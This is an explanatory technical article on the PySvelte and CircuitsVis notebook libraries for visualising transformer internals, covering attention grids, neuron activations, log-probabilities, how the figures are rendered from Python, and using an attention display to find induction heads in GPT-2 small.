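# Interactive widgets for transformer analysis in notebooks: PySvelte and CircuitsVis

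## What the widgets are and what they display

PySvelte and CircuitsVis are software libraries for examining the inside of a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. When a researcher calls one of their Python functions in a notebook, a document that holds both code and its results, an interactive figure of the model's internal numbers appears under the code. Here, "widget" means any interactive figure in a notebook's output, whether or not it can send messages back to Python. Both libraries are tools for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a trained model performs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a complicated binary file.

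A typical use comes from TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide that the researcher Neel Nanda wrote to TransformerLens, his Python library for recording and editing a model's internal numbers. Nanda runs GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on the first line of the GPT-2 paper's abstract. He stores every intermediate result, picks out the attention patterns of the first layer, and writes one line:

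```python
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=gpt2_str_tokens, attention=attention_pattern)
```

Twelve square grids appear beneath it, one for each attention head in the layer, along with the text of the sentence. Moving the pointer over a head brings up that head's grid, and moving it over a word shows which other words the head connects to it. Clicking locks the selection so that it stays when the pointer moves away. The array behind the figure contains 12 × 33 × 33 = 13,068 numbers. As plain text they would fill many screens, and the reader would have to count along rows and columns to match a number to a pair of words.

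### The parts of a transformer that the figures show

The short text "The dog chased the" can illustrate everything the figures display. All the numbers given for it below are invented.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example sentence has four. In GPT-2 the space before a word usually belongs to the token, so labels in a figure often begin with a blank. The example leaves out the special start marker that TransformerLens puts in front of the text by default. A real run with the marker would produce figures with five positions.

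For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back into it. Elhage and colleagues call the vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. They also point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that connect it to the layers, without changing the model's behaviour, so no single number in the vector has special status. Colouring a sentence by any one of them would reveal little, and the common figures instead show attention weights, neuron activations and scores for the next token.

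**Attention.** Each layer has two parts, and the first consists of attention heads. A head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The attention pattern is the grid of weights that fixes how much each destination token (the one that receives information) draws on each source token (the one that supplies it). For one head, the example might look like this:

| Destination (down) / source (across) | The | dog | chased | the |
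|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **dog** | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **chased** | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| **the** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Each row of the grid shows how much the destination token on the left draws on each token in the text. In the last row, the final "the" draws mostly on "chased", somewhat on "dog" and hardly at all on the other two tokens. The upper right half is empty because GPT-2 has causal attention, which means a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. For the same reason, the first "The" can draw only on itself, so its weight must be 1.

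Each row sums to 1 because a function called softmax produces the weights. The head first computes a raw score for every permitted pair of tokens. Softmax then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by the row's total. Suppose the raw scores in the last row are 0.7, 1.6, 2.5 and 0. The exponentials are about 2.0, 5.0, 12.2 and 1.0, which add up to about 20.1, so the weights are 0.10, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.05. Because the weights are shares of a fixed total, a head always draws on at least one token, and a large weight on one token leaves less for the rest.

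The weights then go to work on a second set of numbers. From the residual stream at each source token the head computes a value vector, which has 64 entries in GPT-2 small, and mixes these vectors in the proportions of the row:

result at "the" = 0.10 × v(The) + 0.25 × v(dog) + 0.60 × v(chased) + 0.05 × v(the)

A final matrix turns the result into a vector of 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at "the". The grid shows only the mixing proportions. A weight of 0.60 on "chased" doesn't show whether the head copied the verb's identity, its tense, or almost nothing because the value vector was very short. arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, a lesson from an online course that uses CircuitsVis throughout, also cautions students that a stripe in the grid shows where a head reads but not what it writes.

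BertViz, the tool behind *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), draws these weights as lines instead of a grid. It writes the sentence in two columns and connects the tokens with lines, which are thicker for larger weights. The lines make single connections easy to follow, but patterns across the whole text are easier to see in a grid. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token produces a stripe just below the diagonal. A grid also makes it easy to spot an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token after it.

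**Neurons.** The second part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which has an activation, a single number, at each token. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. For GPT-2 small, that makes 3,072 neurons in each of its twelve layers. If one of them had the activations 0.0, 2.1, 0.3 and 0.0 on the four tokens of the example, a figure would shade "dog" strongly and "chased" faintly, and leave the rest blank.

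These four numbers would fit a neuron for dogs, but also one for animals, for nouns, for the subject of a sentence, or for whatever comes after "The" at the start of a text. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that attention patterns and neuron activations over text are often visualised, and warns that interpreting the visualisations takes human effort and can lead to overgeneralisation.

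**Logits and log-probabilities.** After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at each position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 logits per position. Softmax, which also produced the attention weights, turns the logits into probabilities. The table shows the prediction after "The dog chased the", as if the vocabulary had only four tokens.

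| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.0 | 0.662 | −0.41 |
| ball | 3.0 | 0.244 | −1.41 |
| car | 2.0 | 0.090 | −2.41 |
| of | −1.0 | 0.004 | −5.41 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is never positive, and it gets closer to zero as the model becomes more certain. Within one prediction, log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant (here 4.41), so both scales give the candidates the same order and spacing. Log-probabilities are better for comparing confidence across positions. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a logit of 4.0 can stand for very different degrees of confidence at two positions.

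The model makes a prediction at every position in a text, so each actual token can be checked for the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens. If the example model gave "chased" a probability of 0.05 after "The dog", the log-probability of that token is about −3.0. The loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts, is the average of these values over a text, with the minus sign dropped. On the sentence from Nanda's demonstration, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.999, which corresponds to a typical probability of a little under 2 per cent for each actual token.

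### Notebooks, and the gap between Python and the web

A notebook, such as Jupyter or Google Colab, is a document made up of prose cells and code cells. When a researcher runs a code cell, its output appears directly beneath it. The code runs in a separate Python process called the kernel, which keeps the model and its data in memory between cells. A researcher can therefore load a model once and then run dozens of small analyses on it.

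The researcher views the notebook in a web browser or an editor that can display web content. The kernel may run on the same laptop, but when the work needs a powerful graphics processor, it often runs on a remote machine, such as one Google supplies through Colab. The numbers are therefore in the kernel, while the picture has to appear in the browser or editor. The two programs also use different languages. The browser uses HTML for structure, CSS for appearance and JavaScript for behaviour.

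In the README of *PySvelte*, Anthropic describes an "awkward mismatch" between deep learning and data visualization. Deep learning researchers use Python because its libraries make it easy to define neural networks and train them across many processors, while web standards provide a rich environment for visualizing data. Anthropic considered it a significant handicap to train models in JavaScript or draw visualizations in Python, but few people find it easy to work in both environments. One stated aim of PySvelte was to let researchers who know nothing about web technology use figures their colleagues had made.

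Python does have general libraries for interactive charts, which lessen the handicap. Nanda uses one of them, Plotly, for heatmaps and line plots in the same demonstration notebook, and a heatmap of an attention pattern needs no custom web code. But Plotly handles duplicate axis labels badly, as Nanda remarks in a code comment, and ordinary sentences often repeat words, so he attaches a position number to every token before he draws the chart. The reader then sees a row of numbered labels along an axis, where a readable sentence would be more useful. A purpose-built widget has a clearer advantage in figures that show text as readable sentences and let the reader point at a token and see another part of the figure respond.

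### The two libraries

Anthropic, an AI company, published PySvelte in December 2021. The library is named after Svelte, a framework for building web interfaces out of components, which are reusable pieces that each draw one kind of figure from the data they receive. It came with one substantial example, an attention display named AttentionMulti that Anthropic had developed for its own research. The company presented the code as a demonstration of one possible approach, promised no support, and archived the repository on 23 December 2021. Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis* (2022), whose repository dates from 5 November 2022. CircuitsVis uses React, another web framework, and its figures work in both Python notebooks and ordinary web pages. Nanda, who had by then left Anthropic's interpretability team for independent research, describes CircuitsVis as based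 on PySvelte.

PySvelte is mainly a way for researchers to make their own figures, while CircuitsVis is a collection of ready-made ones that they can install with `pip install circuitsvis`.

| Figure | What the researcher supplies | What appears under the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Attention grids | The tokens, and an array of weights ordered by head, destination and source | One grid per head, with heads and tokens that respond to the pointer |
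| Coloured tokens | The tokens, and one number for each | The text, with each token shaded according to its number |
| Neuron activations over text | The tokens, and one number per token for each neuron | Shaded text for whichever neuron the reader selects |
| Top tokens | Tokens and the values by which to rank them | A short table of the tokens at the head of the ranking |
| Log-probabilities | The tokens, and the model's log-probabilities at each position | The text, with the leading candidates for the next token at each point |

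The attention figures are in the module `circuitsvis.attention`. It includes `attention_patterns`, which produced the display in Nanda's demonstration, and `attention_heads`, which another TransformerLens notebook uses. The function `colored_tokens`, in `circuitsvis.tokens`, displays shaded text. TransformerLensOrg, the group that hosts the code, maintains a demo page with all the figures, where each Python function shares its name with the corresponding web component. At the top of his notebook, before loading a model, Nanda calls `hello`, which only displays a greeting, to check that figures appear.

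Of these, `colored_tokens` makes the fewest assumptions. It needs a list of tokens and a list of numbers of the same length, and the numbers can come from anywhere. For the invented neuron above, the call would be:

```python
colored_tokens(["The", " dog", " chased", " the"], [0.0, 2.1, 0.3, 0.0])
```

The same function could also take the last row of the attention grid or the log-probability of each token. The shading doesn't distinguish an attention weight from a neuron's activation, so the researcher has to keep track of which quantity is on the screen. The attention display has stricter input requirements. It needs three dimensions in a fixed order, so a single head's grid has to be passed as a stack of one. If someone swaps the last two dimensions by mistake, the array still has the right shape, but the filled half of the grid moves to the upper right, which in a causal model like GPT-2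 shows that destinations and sources have been swapped.

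## How a Python call becomes an interactive figure

When a researcher calls `colored_tokens`, the browser needs the data from the kernel and a JavaScript program to draw the shaded sentence. PySvelte and CircuitsVis both put the data into HTML that the notebook displays under the cell. PySvelte compiles the drawing program on the machine that runs the kernel, whereas CircuitsVis has the browser download one that the maintainers compiled and published beforehand. Most of the practical differences between the two libraries follow from how they supply this program.

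### PySvelte compiles on the researcher's machine

A PySvelte figure starts as a file in the library's `src/` folder. The introductory example from Anthropic, `src/Hello.svelte`, only displays a greeting:

```html
<script>
    export let name;
</script>
<h2>Hello {name}!</h2>
```

The line `export let name` declares an input that code outside the component can set. The last line is an ordinary HTML heading, except that Svelte replaces the curly braces and their contents with the value of the input. Once the file is in the folder, Python has a function of the same name:

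```python
pysvelte.Hello(name="Ada")
```

A browser can't run a `.svelte` file because Svelte has its own syntax. A compiler first has to translate the file into JavaScript, and the compiler needs Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. PySvelte starts this process from Python, using npm (Node's package manager) and Webpack (which bundles JavaScript files), and then inserts the result into the notebook page. The researcher types no build commands and can press Tab to see which arguments the new function accepts.

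Every argument must be named. Anthropic considered it too fragile to match values to inputs by their order, since the order can change whenever someone edits the component. For example, if a colleague adds an input for the greeting above `name`, an old notebook that passed "Ada" by position would now set the greeting instead of the name. Naming the argument prevents this error.

Strings, numbers and lists have obvious counterparts in JavaScript. NumPy arrays, the usual Python format for grids of numbers, have none, so PySvelte turns them into NdArrays, a format from the SciJs collection of scientific JavaScript libraries. An NdArray keeps all its numbers in one long list, along with the shape of the grid, and calculates where in the list each number is. Take the attention weights from the first layer of GPT-2 small in Nanda's demonstration, with 12 heads and 33 tokens. In the usual row-by-row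 order, the weight for head h, destination d and source s is at

position = 1,089 × h + 33 × d + s

where all counts start at zero and 1,089 is 33 × 33. The last head, destination and source are numbers 11, 32 and 32, which gives position 13,067, the last of the 13,068 numbers. A component can pick out one head or one row this way without copying the rest of the array, which is useful when the view changes with every movement of the pointer.

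The Python function returns an `Html` object, which appears as a figure if it is the last thing the cell computes. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *The _repr_html_ method in Jupyter notebooks* that any Python class can have a `_repr_html_` method, and that Jupyter shows the HTML it returns in place of the object. Jupyter automatically displays only a cell's final value, so a researcher who wants two PySvelte figures from one cell adds `.show()` to the earlier one. Researchers can also add `Html` objects together, for example a heading and two figures, to build a longer page that PySvelte can publish.

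A component can have a companion Python file, such as `src/Hello.py`, which runs before the data goes to JavaScript. In Anthropic's example, this file rejects an empty name or a name without a capital letter. If a researcher types "ada", Python stops with an error message under the cell. Without the check, the mistake would show up only in the browser, as a wrong or blank figure, and a researcher who doesn't know web programming would have little idea where to look. For an attention display, a similar check could catch swapped destinations and sources. The file can also hold documentation and argument types, or change the data.

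Before PySvelte, Lucid, a library for visualising neural networks, let researchers write a Svelte component directly in a notebook cell. In one Lucid tutorial, the cell starts with the line `%%html_define_svelte SemanticDict`, followed by the component's code. The notebook installs the Svelte compiler through npm, compiles the cell, and makes the component available to Python as `lucid_svelte.SemanticDict`. The figure shows a photograph next to a row of small images. When the reader points at part of the photograph, the images change to show what the four most active neurons at that position respond to. PySvelte moved components out of single notebooks into a shared folder, where colleagues could reuse them, and added the named arguments and the companion files.

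### Why PySvelte was hard to use outside Anthropic

Anthropic's stated goals for PySvelte are that custom figures be easy to make with Svelte and use from Python, modular and reusable, easy to publish as standalone pages, and usable by colleagues without web skills. These goals suit a team in which a few people write components and the others call them. One member can install Node on the shared machines and write `config.py`, which connects the library to the company's storage.

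Outsiders had to do all of this themselves. The README opens with a warning in capital letters that the library is "totally unsupported" and that many features won't work until users write their own `config.py`. Archiving had also made the repository read-only, so anyone who wanted to fix or improve the library had to work in a separate copy, called a fork.

The code was hard to install because it lacked the setup file that tells pip, Python's installer, what to install and where. It also needed Node and npm, which pip doesn't normally provide. Google Colab users had to reinstall everything each session because Colab's machines are temporary. Even after installation, the compile step made the library fairly slow. The only substantial ready-made figure it offered outsiders was the attention display.

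Nanda made a fork of PySvelte that pip could install directly from GitHub. An early version of TransformerLens' demonstration notebook includes the install command and instructions for getting a newer version of Node that "makes PySvelte work way faster". Unseal, another interpretability library for transformers, used a different fork for its figures. Its users had to download the fork, install it with pip, and then install npm separately. The developers expected the rest of Unseal to work without PySvelte but didn't guarantee it. A later fork on PyPI still has Anthropic's README, including the warning that the library is unsupported.

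Oliver Balfour spent about a day working on Nanda's fork, then decided that a simpler library would be better than more repairs. Balfour's rewrite replaced Svelte with Web Components, a browser standard for defining new HTML elements, and Lit, a small JavaScript library that makes them easier to write. Browsers can run this code directly, so the rewrite was a small set of Python and HTML files that needed neither Node nor a compile step. Balfour found that writing a component felt much the same as in Svelte, because the code looks almost identical apart from Svelte's special syntax.

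The whole rewrite came to about 150 lines, which Balfour took as a sign that the design was right, but it then contained only the basic machinery for notebooks and a small part of the attention display. Its length shows that the code connecting Python to the browser can be very short. It is less informative about the size of a full collection of figures, where most of the code draws the figures and handles pointer input. Balfour had a grant to add more figures, documentation and a link to TransformerLens, then still called EasyTransformer.

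Nanda's demonstration notebooks for TransformerLens use CircuitsVis, the library he wrote with Cooney. CircuitsVis is again built on a framework that needs compiling, React, but its maintainers now do the compiling. The early TransformerLens notebook installs CircuitsVis by default. The commands for installing PySvelte are commented out, with a note that PySvelte is unmaintained but can serve as a backup if CircuitsVis isn't working.

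### The HTML behind a CircuitsVis call

CircuitsVis combines React components, which the maintainers publish on npm, with a Python package containing a short function for each component. `pip install circuitsvis` installs the Python package, and the browser fetches the compiled components when it renders a figure.

The simplest example is the greeting that Nanda uses to check that figures appear. The early TransformerLens notebook preserves the HTML that `cv.examples.hello("Neel")` produces. Without some of its formatting, and with a placeholder for the web address, it looks like this:

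```html
<div id="circuits-vis-056bcb82-ac45"></div>
<script type="module">
  import { render, Hello } from "(address of the CircuitsVis file)";
  render("circuits-vis-056bcb82-ac45", Hello, {"name": "Neel"});
</script>
```

The first line is a `div`, an empty container that reserves a place on the page. Its long identifier distinguishes it from the containers for other figures, since a notebook may have dozens. If two containers had the same identifier, the second figure could appear in the first figure's container.

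The `script` element has the type `module`, so it can import code from another file. Here, the browser downloads that file from unpkg, a CDN that serves packages from the npm registry. The script imports `Hello`, the component that draws the greeting, and `render`, a function that puts a component on the page. It then calls `render` with the container's identifier, the component, and the data, and React fills the empty container with the greeting.

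The data is in JSON, a text format for lists and labelled values that nearly every programming language can read. All the other figures can work in the same way with a different component and different data. For the invented dog neuron, the component would be `ColoredTokens` and the data would be:

```json
{"tokens": ["The", " dog", " chased", " the"],
 "values": [0.0, 2.1, 0.3, 0.0]}
```

JSON has no type for multidimensional arrays, so an attention pattern becomes a list of heads, where each head is a list of rows and each row is a list of weights. This format is simple and easy to inspect, but numbers take up more space as text than in memory.

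The same `render` function works without Python. According to TransformerLensOrg's instructions for web developers, anyone can put a container and a script like these on an ordinary web page. A second version of the file supports older browsers that can't import modules. The Python half of the library therefore only has to convert the researcher's data, fill in the HTML and pass the result to the notebook.

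As with PySvelte, the figure appears automatically only when it is the final value of a cell. Later in the notebook, Nanda creates the attention figure inside a hook, a function that runs while the model processes text. That figure is not the cell's final value, so he passes it to the notebook's `display` function.

### What compiling in advance saves and costs

CircuitsVis users need neither Node nor a compiler, because the components on the CDN are already compiled. TransformerLensOrg lists Node as a requirement only for people who want to create new figures. The current TransformerLens notebook still installs "a faster Node version" when it runs in Colab. The early notebook used the same command to speed up PySvelte, so the line is probably a leftover, and CircuitsVis figures should appear without it.

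In return, the browser needs a network connection to display the figure, because it has to download the components. A researcher can use CircuitsVis with a kernel on a cluster that has no internet access, as long as the laptop displaying the notebook is online. If the model and notebook are both on an offline laptop, the calculation will succeed but the figure may stay blank, unless the browser has cached the file. PySvelte needs more software before it can make a figure, but it puts the compiled code into the page, so the browser doesn't have to fetch the component from a CDN.

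Downloading the library doesn't send the model's data to the CDN. The browser requests the same file whatever the figure shows, and the tokens and activations stay in the notebook page, where `render` reads them. This is some reassurance for researchers who work with confidential text or unreleased models, although their notebook still runs code from an outside server.

TransformerLensOrg warns contributors that a new figure is available on the CDN only after it is in the latest production release. Until then, a contributor can have the Python function locally while the public file lacks the component it needs. The library therefore has a development mode that doesn't use the CDN.

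The web address can also cause a mismatch between the Python code and the components. The address in the early `hello` output has no version number, and neither does the one in TransformerLensOrg's instructions for web pages, which are unchanged in version 1.43.3 of the npm package. When an address has no version number, unpkg supplies the newest release, so a correction to a component can reach an old notebook without any action from its owner. But if the maintainers rename an input from `values` to `scores`, for example, an old Python function will still send `values`, and the new component won't find its data. An address with a fixed version would prevent this mismatch, but the notebook would miss later corrections. PySvelte avoids this problem because its Python code and components are in the same folder.

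### One-way and two-way figures

In both libraries, once the HTML is in the page, the figure runs entirely in the browser. Readers can point, click and select, but these actions don't reach the kernel or the model.

Some other notebook figures stay connected to the Python kernel. *Any notebook served* (Manz, Gehlenborg and Abdennur, 2024) defines a Jupyter Widget as a pair of programs, one in the kernel and one in the browser, that send each other messages. Dragging a slider can change a variable in Python, and running a cell that changes the variable can move the slider. Manz and colleagues contrast these widgets with HTML displays, which have no such exchange with the kernel.

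By this definition, neither PySvelte nor CircuitsVis produces Jupyter Widgets, because their figures receive data from Python but don't send any back. In the `hello` output, `render` receives a container, a component and some data, and the script contains no code that sends anything to the kernel. PySvelte returns an `Html` object, and Anthropic describes how to pass data from Python to a component but gives no method for sending a selection or a click back.

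A one-way figure can still be interactive, using the data it already has. If the weights for all twelve heads are in the page, the reader can switch between heads, highlight a token's row or enlarge one grid, and the figure responds at once because it doesn't have to wait for a remote machine. A component can also calculate new quantities in JavaScript, such as the average of several heads. Whoever creates the figure has to anticipate what readers will want to look at and include the data for it. In Lucid's photograph example, the Python code finds the four most active neurons at every position in the image before it creates the figure. The reader can then point to any position and see those four neurons, but can't see the fifth most active one.

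The figure can't do anything that requires running the model. The reader can't change "dog" to "cat" in the displayed sentence and see new attention weights, or click on a head to switch it off and see the effect on the prediction. The figure also can't send the number of the selected head to Python, so the researcher reads it off the screen, types it into the next cell and runs the model again. In the TransformerLens notebook, for instance, Nanda switches off a head in the first layer by setting a variable to the head's number and attaching a hook that replaces its value vectors with zeros.

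With a two-way widget, a researcher could run the same experiment by clicking on a head. The browser would send the head's number to the kernel, and Python would run the model without that head and send the new prediction back to the figure. This would be convenient for trying all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, although a short Python loop could do the same and would leave a record of what the researcher had tried. The widget would also need a running kernel with the model loaded, and would have to wait whenever the kernel was busy.

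Two-way widgets were also much harder to build and install when the two libraries appeared. According to Manz and colleagues, Jupyter standardised the messages between the two programs but did not specify how a notebook should find and load the browser half. JupyterLab, Colab and Visual Studio Code each used a different method, and developers had to adapt their widgets to every one. On a shared server, an administrator often had to install the browser half before anyone could use it. The standard template for a new widget created more than 50 files. Manz and colleagues later wrote anywidget to remove most of this work. PySvelte and CircuitsVis largely avoided it because notebook programs can generally display HTML without an extension.

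A one-way figure also keeps the numbers from the moment of the call, so it can still work after the kernel has shut down, as long as the browser can load the drawing code. But if the researcher edits the prompt or switches off a head in a later cell, the earlier figures keep showing the old results, with nothing to mark them as out of date, until someone reruns their cells.

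## Finding an induction head with an attention display

An induction head is a good first target for an attention display because it produces a recognizable pattern in the grid. At each token, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. If a text repeats itself exactly, a researcher can predict which cells should show high attention. Nanda does this with GPT-2 small in his demonstration notebook and finds a clear induction head in layer 5.

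### From the model to the figure

Six lines of Python put one layer's attention patterns on the screen:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
tokens = model.to_tokens(text)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, remove_batch_dim=True)
pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]
labels = model.to_str_tokens(text)
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=labels, attention=pattern)
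```

The first line loads the model, and the second converts the text into integer token IDs. The third line calls `run_with_cache`, which runs the model and returns the logits and a cache, a dictionary of nearly every activation from the run. The fourth line looks up the attention pattern of layer 0 by name. TransformerLens counts layers, heads and positions from zero, so layer 0 is the first layer. The fifth line splits the text into readable tokens for labels, and the last passes the labels and pattern to the widget.

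With the sentence from the GPT-2 abstract, `pattern` has the shape 12 × 33 × 33 and `labels` has 33 entries. To see layer 5, the researcher changes the 0 in the name to a 5 and runs the last lines again. The model doesn't need to run again because the cache already contains the attention patterns for all twelve layers.

Storing every activation is convenient for a small model and a short sentence, but a larger model or a longer text can use up the memory. The researcher can limit what TransformerLens stores with `names_filter`, which lists the activations to keep, and can end the run early with `stop_at_layer`. To get the attention patterns of layer 0, Nanda keeps only that activation and stops the model at layer 1. He then checks that the patterns are identical to those from the full run.

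In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of the April release, Larson (2026) recommends loading the model with `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")` in new code. `HookedTransformer` still works throughout version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, `run_with_cache` works as before and the attention pattern keeps its name, so the steps after loading hardly change. The new loader skips some weight simplifications that the old one made by default. Apart from rounding, these simplifications don't affect the attention patterns, and calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores them for analyses that depend on them.

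### Common errors in the input

The widget needs an array with exactly three dimensions and one label for each position. Language models process texts in batches, so every activation starts with a batch dimension, even for a single text. A frequent mistake is to leave this fourth dimension in. The argument `remove_batch_dim=True` drops it. Without this argument, the pattern has shape 1 × 12 × 33 × 33, and the researcher has to select the first text with `[0]`, as the tutorial *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* does in its call to CircuitsVis. Anyone who copies lines from both notebooks may apply both fixes, in which case `[0]` selects head 0 instead of the first text and removes the head dimension.

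Selecting a single head also removes the head dimension. `pattern[5]` is a 33 × 33 grid, while `pattern[5:6]` contains the same numbers in the 1 × 33 × 33 shape the widget expects. Nanda gets the same result by adding a dimension with `[None, :, :]`. Either way, the array no longer records which head it came from, so printing the layer and head number above the figure is useful.

When the labels don't match the grid, the start marker is the first thing to check. "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" has nine words but ten positions, because the marker takes up one. If the researcher types only the nine words as labels, the list is one short, and "The" ends up on the marker's row. Labels also fall out of line when a word splits into several tokens. In GPT-2, " Claire" with a leading space is one token, but "Claire" at the very start of a text becomes "Cl" and "aire". TransformerLens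 also pads the shorter texts in a batch to the length of the longest, so "The cat sat on the mat." has eight positions by itself but ten when batched with a ten-position sentence.

Two checks before the call catch most of these errors:

```python
assert pattern.ndim == 3
assert pattern.shape[1] == pattern.shape[2] == len(labels)
```

They can't catch labels from the wrong text if it happens to have the right length. This is a real risk in interpretability work because researchers often write sets of prompts with equal token counts to compare them position by position. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, another of Nanda's notebooks, uses eight such prompts with 15 tokens each. The labels of any one would fit the grid of any other, and the figure would look normal with "John" where "Mary" should be. Taking the labels from the same variable that went into the model avoids the problem.

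### Reading the grids

The display has a small grid for every head and a larger one at the top left for the head under the pointer. Stripes and bright columns are recognisable in the small grids, so the reader can scan twelve heads in a few seconds and choose one to look at closely. The text alongside then shows which words are involved in the pattern.

The reader can colour the text by destination or by source. The destination view shows which tokens the selected token attends to, which is a row of the grid. The source view shows which later tokens attend to the selected one, which is a column. The two views need to be read differently because only the rows have a fixed total. In the invented grid for "The dog chased the", every row adds up to 1, but the column for the first "The" adds up to 2.00 and the column for the final "the" to 0.05. Early tokens tend to have larger column totals because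 more positions can attend to them. Strong colours in the source view may therefore mean only that the selected token comes early.

Four kinds of head have shapes that are easy to learn:

| Head | What each destination attends to | Shape in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The token one position earlier | A stripe just below the main diagonal |
| Head at rest | The first token | A bright column along the left edge |
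| Duplicate-token head | An earlier copy of the same token | Single cells in ordinary text, a stripe if the whole text repeats |
| Induction head | The token after an earlier copy | Like a duplicate-token head, but one cell further right |

The column along the left edge is very common, and it usually means that the head is doing little at those positions. A head's attention weights must sum to one at each position, so heads in trained models tend to put their unused weight on the first token. This is one reason TransformerLens adds the start marker, which can take that weight without disturbing the first real word. This matters most in short prompts. In one of Nanda's tests, GPT-2 small was given a sentence about Claire and Mary to complete with the right name. The logit for "Claire" was 6.754 higher than the logit for "Mary" with the marker, but only 2.782 higher without it.

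A bright left column, meaning heavy attention to the first token, is weak evidence of how a head behaves on other texts. If a sentence has no repeated words, an induction head has no earlier copy to match and will probably look inactive. The researcher therefore has to choose a text that contains repetition.

Real heads also rarely match a shape perfectly. On random text, head 2 in layer 2 of GPT-2 small gives an average of 48 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Its grid should show a stripe below the diagonal, but about half of its attention is elsewhere.

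### Why an induction head leaves a stripe

*How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2023) illustrates induction in ordinary text with the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex". A model that uses the earlier name should continue with "Hart". With the start marker at position 0, the first "Alex" is at position 4, "Hart" at 5 and the second "Alex" at 11. An induction head should attend from position 11 to position 5 to copy the surname.

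The head attends to the token after the match so that it can copy that token as its prediction of what comes next. As the online note *Induction Heads* explains, a head that attended to the matching "Alex" and copied it would predict "Alex" again.

One head can't do this alone. The head at the second "Alex" has to find the token that followed an earlier "Alex", but the token "Hart" itself contains no information about its neighbour. A previous-token head adds that information. At position 5, it attends to position 4 and writes information about "Alex" to the residual stream. The induction head at position 11 uses this information to attend to position 5 and copies "Hart" from it. The induction head therefore has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head, so the smallest model that can do this has two layers.

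The tutorial follows the example through in a two-layer model. It first replaces each head's output with that head's output on a prompt with a different name, to find which replacements change the prediction. Four heads stood out, and the author viewed their attention patterns in CircuitsVis. In layer 0, head 2 looked like a previous-token head and head 1 like a duplicate-token head. In layer 1, head 6 attended from the final "Alex" to "Hart", as expected of an induction head. Head 1 of layer 1 also affected the prediction, but the author couldn't recognise its pattern.

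In this prompt the induction head has only one chance to show itself, in the cell for destination 11 and source 5. One bright cell is weak evidence, since a head that attends to surnames, or to capitalised words, could produce it too. Repeating a whole sequence gives the head a chance at every position in the second copy. Take the sequence A B C D A B C D, with positions 0 to 7 and no start marker:

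| Destination | Earlier copy | Token after the copy | Distance back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 4 | A at 0 | B at 1 | 3 |
| B at 5 | B at 1 | C at 2 | 3 |
| C at 6 | C at 2 | D at 3 | 3 |
| D at 7 | D at 3 | A at 4 | 3 |

The distance is the same in every row. In general, if the sequence has L tokens and the destination is at position p in the second copy, the earlier copy is at p − L and the token after it at p − L + 1. The distance from the destination is

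p − (p − L + 1) = L − 1

Cells at a constant distance form a line parallel to the main diagonal, so an induction head produces a stripe L − 1 cells below it. A duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token, produces a stripe L cells below the diagonal. A start marker would increase every position by one but not change the distances.

The upper half of the grid should have no such stripe, because the first A, B, C and D have no earlier copies for the head to match.

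### Scoring all 144 heads

For the test on GPT-2 small, Nanda draws ten sequences of 50 random tokens and repeats each one to make ten texts of 100 tokens. Random tokens have no grammar, subject or surnames that could otherwise explain a bright cell. They also make the model's behaviour easy to check, because GPT-2 small predicts very badly over the first 50 tokens and very well as soon as the repetition begins. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, a later lesson in the online course that uses CircuitsVis, presents the same experiment and describes the model as one that "learns from gibberish".

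With L = 50, an induction head should attend 49 positions back. The induction score of a head is the average weight it puts there:

score = average of A[p, p − 49]

where A is the head's attention pattern and the average covers all ten texts and the positions along the stripe. A hook on each layer's attention pattern picks out the stripe with one line:

```python
stripe = pattern.diagonal(dim1=-2, dim2=-1, offset=1-seq_len)
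```

The last two dimensions of `pattern` are destination and source, and the offset of −49 selects the diagonal 49 cells below the main one. Averaging the selected weights gives one score per head. The hook does this while the model runs, so the notebook keeps 144 scores instead of the 14.4 million attention weights computed on these texts.

The sign of the offset is easy to get wrong. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses a positive offset for the same stripe, which works because the notebook also names the two dimensions in the opposite order. Combining the positive offset with the order shown above makes the code read the empty upper right half of the grid, so every head scores zero.

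A head that put all its weight on the expected token every time would score 1, while one that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.014. Nanda plots the scores as a heatmap with layers down the side and heads along the bottom. Head 5 in layer 5 stands out with an extremely high score.

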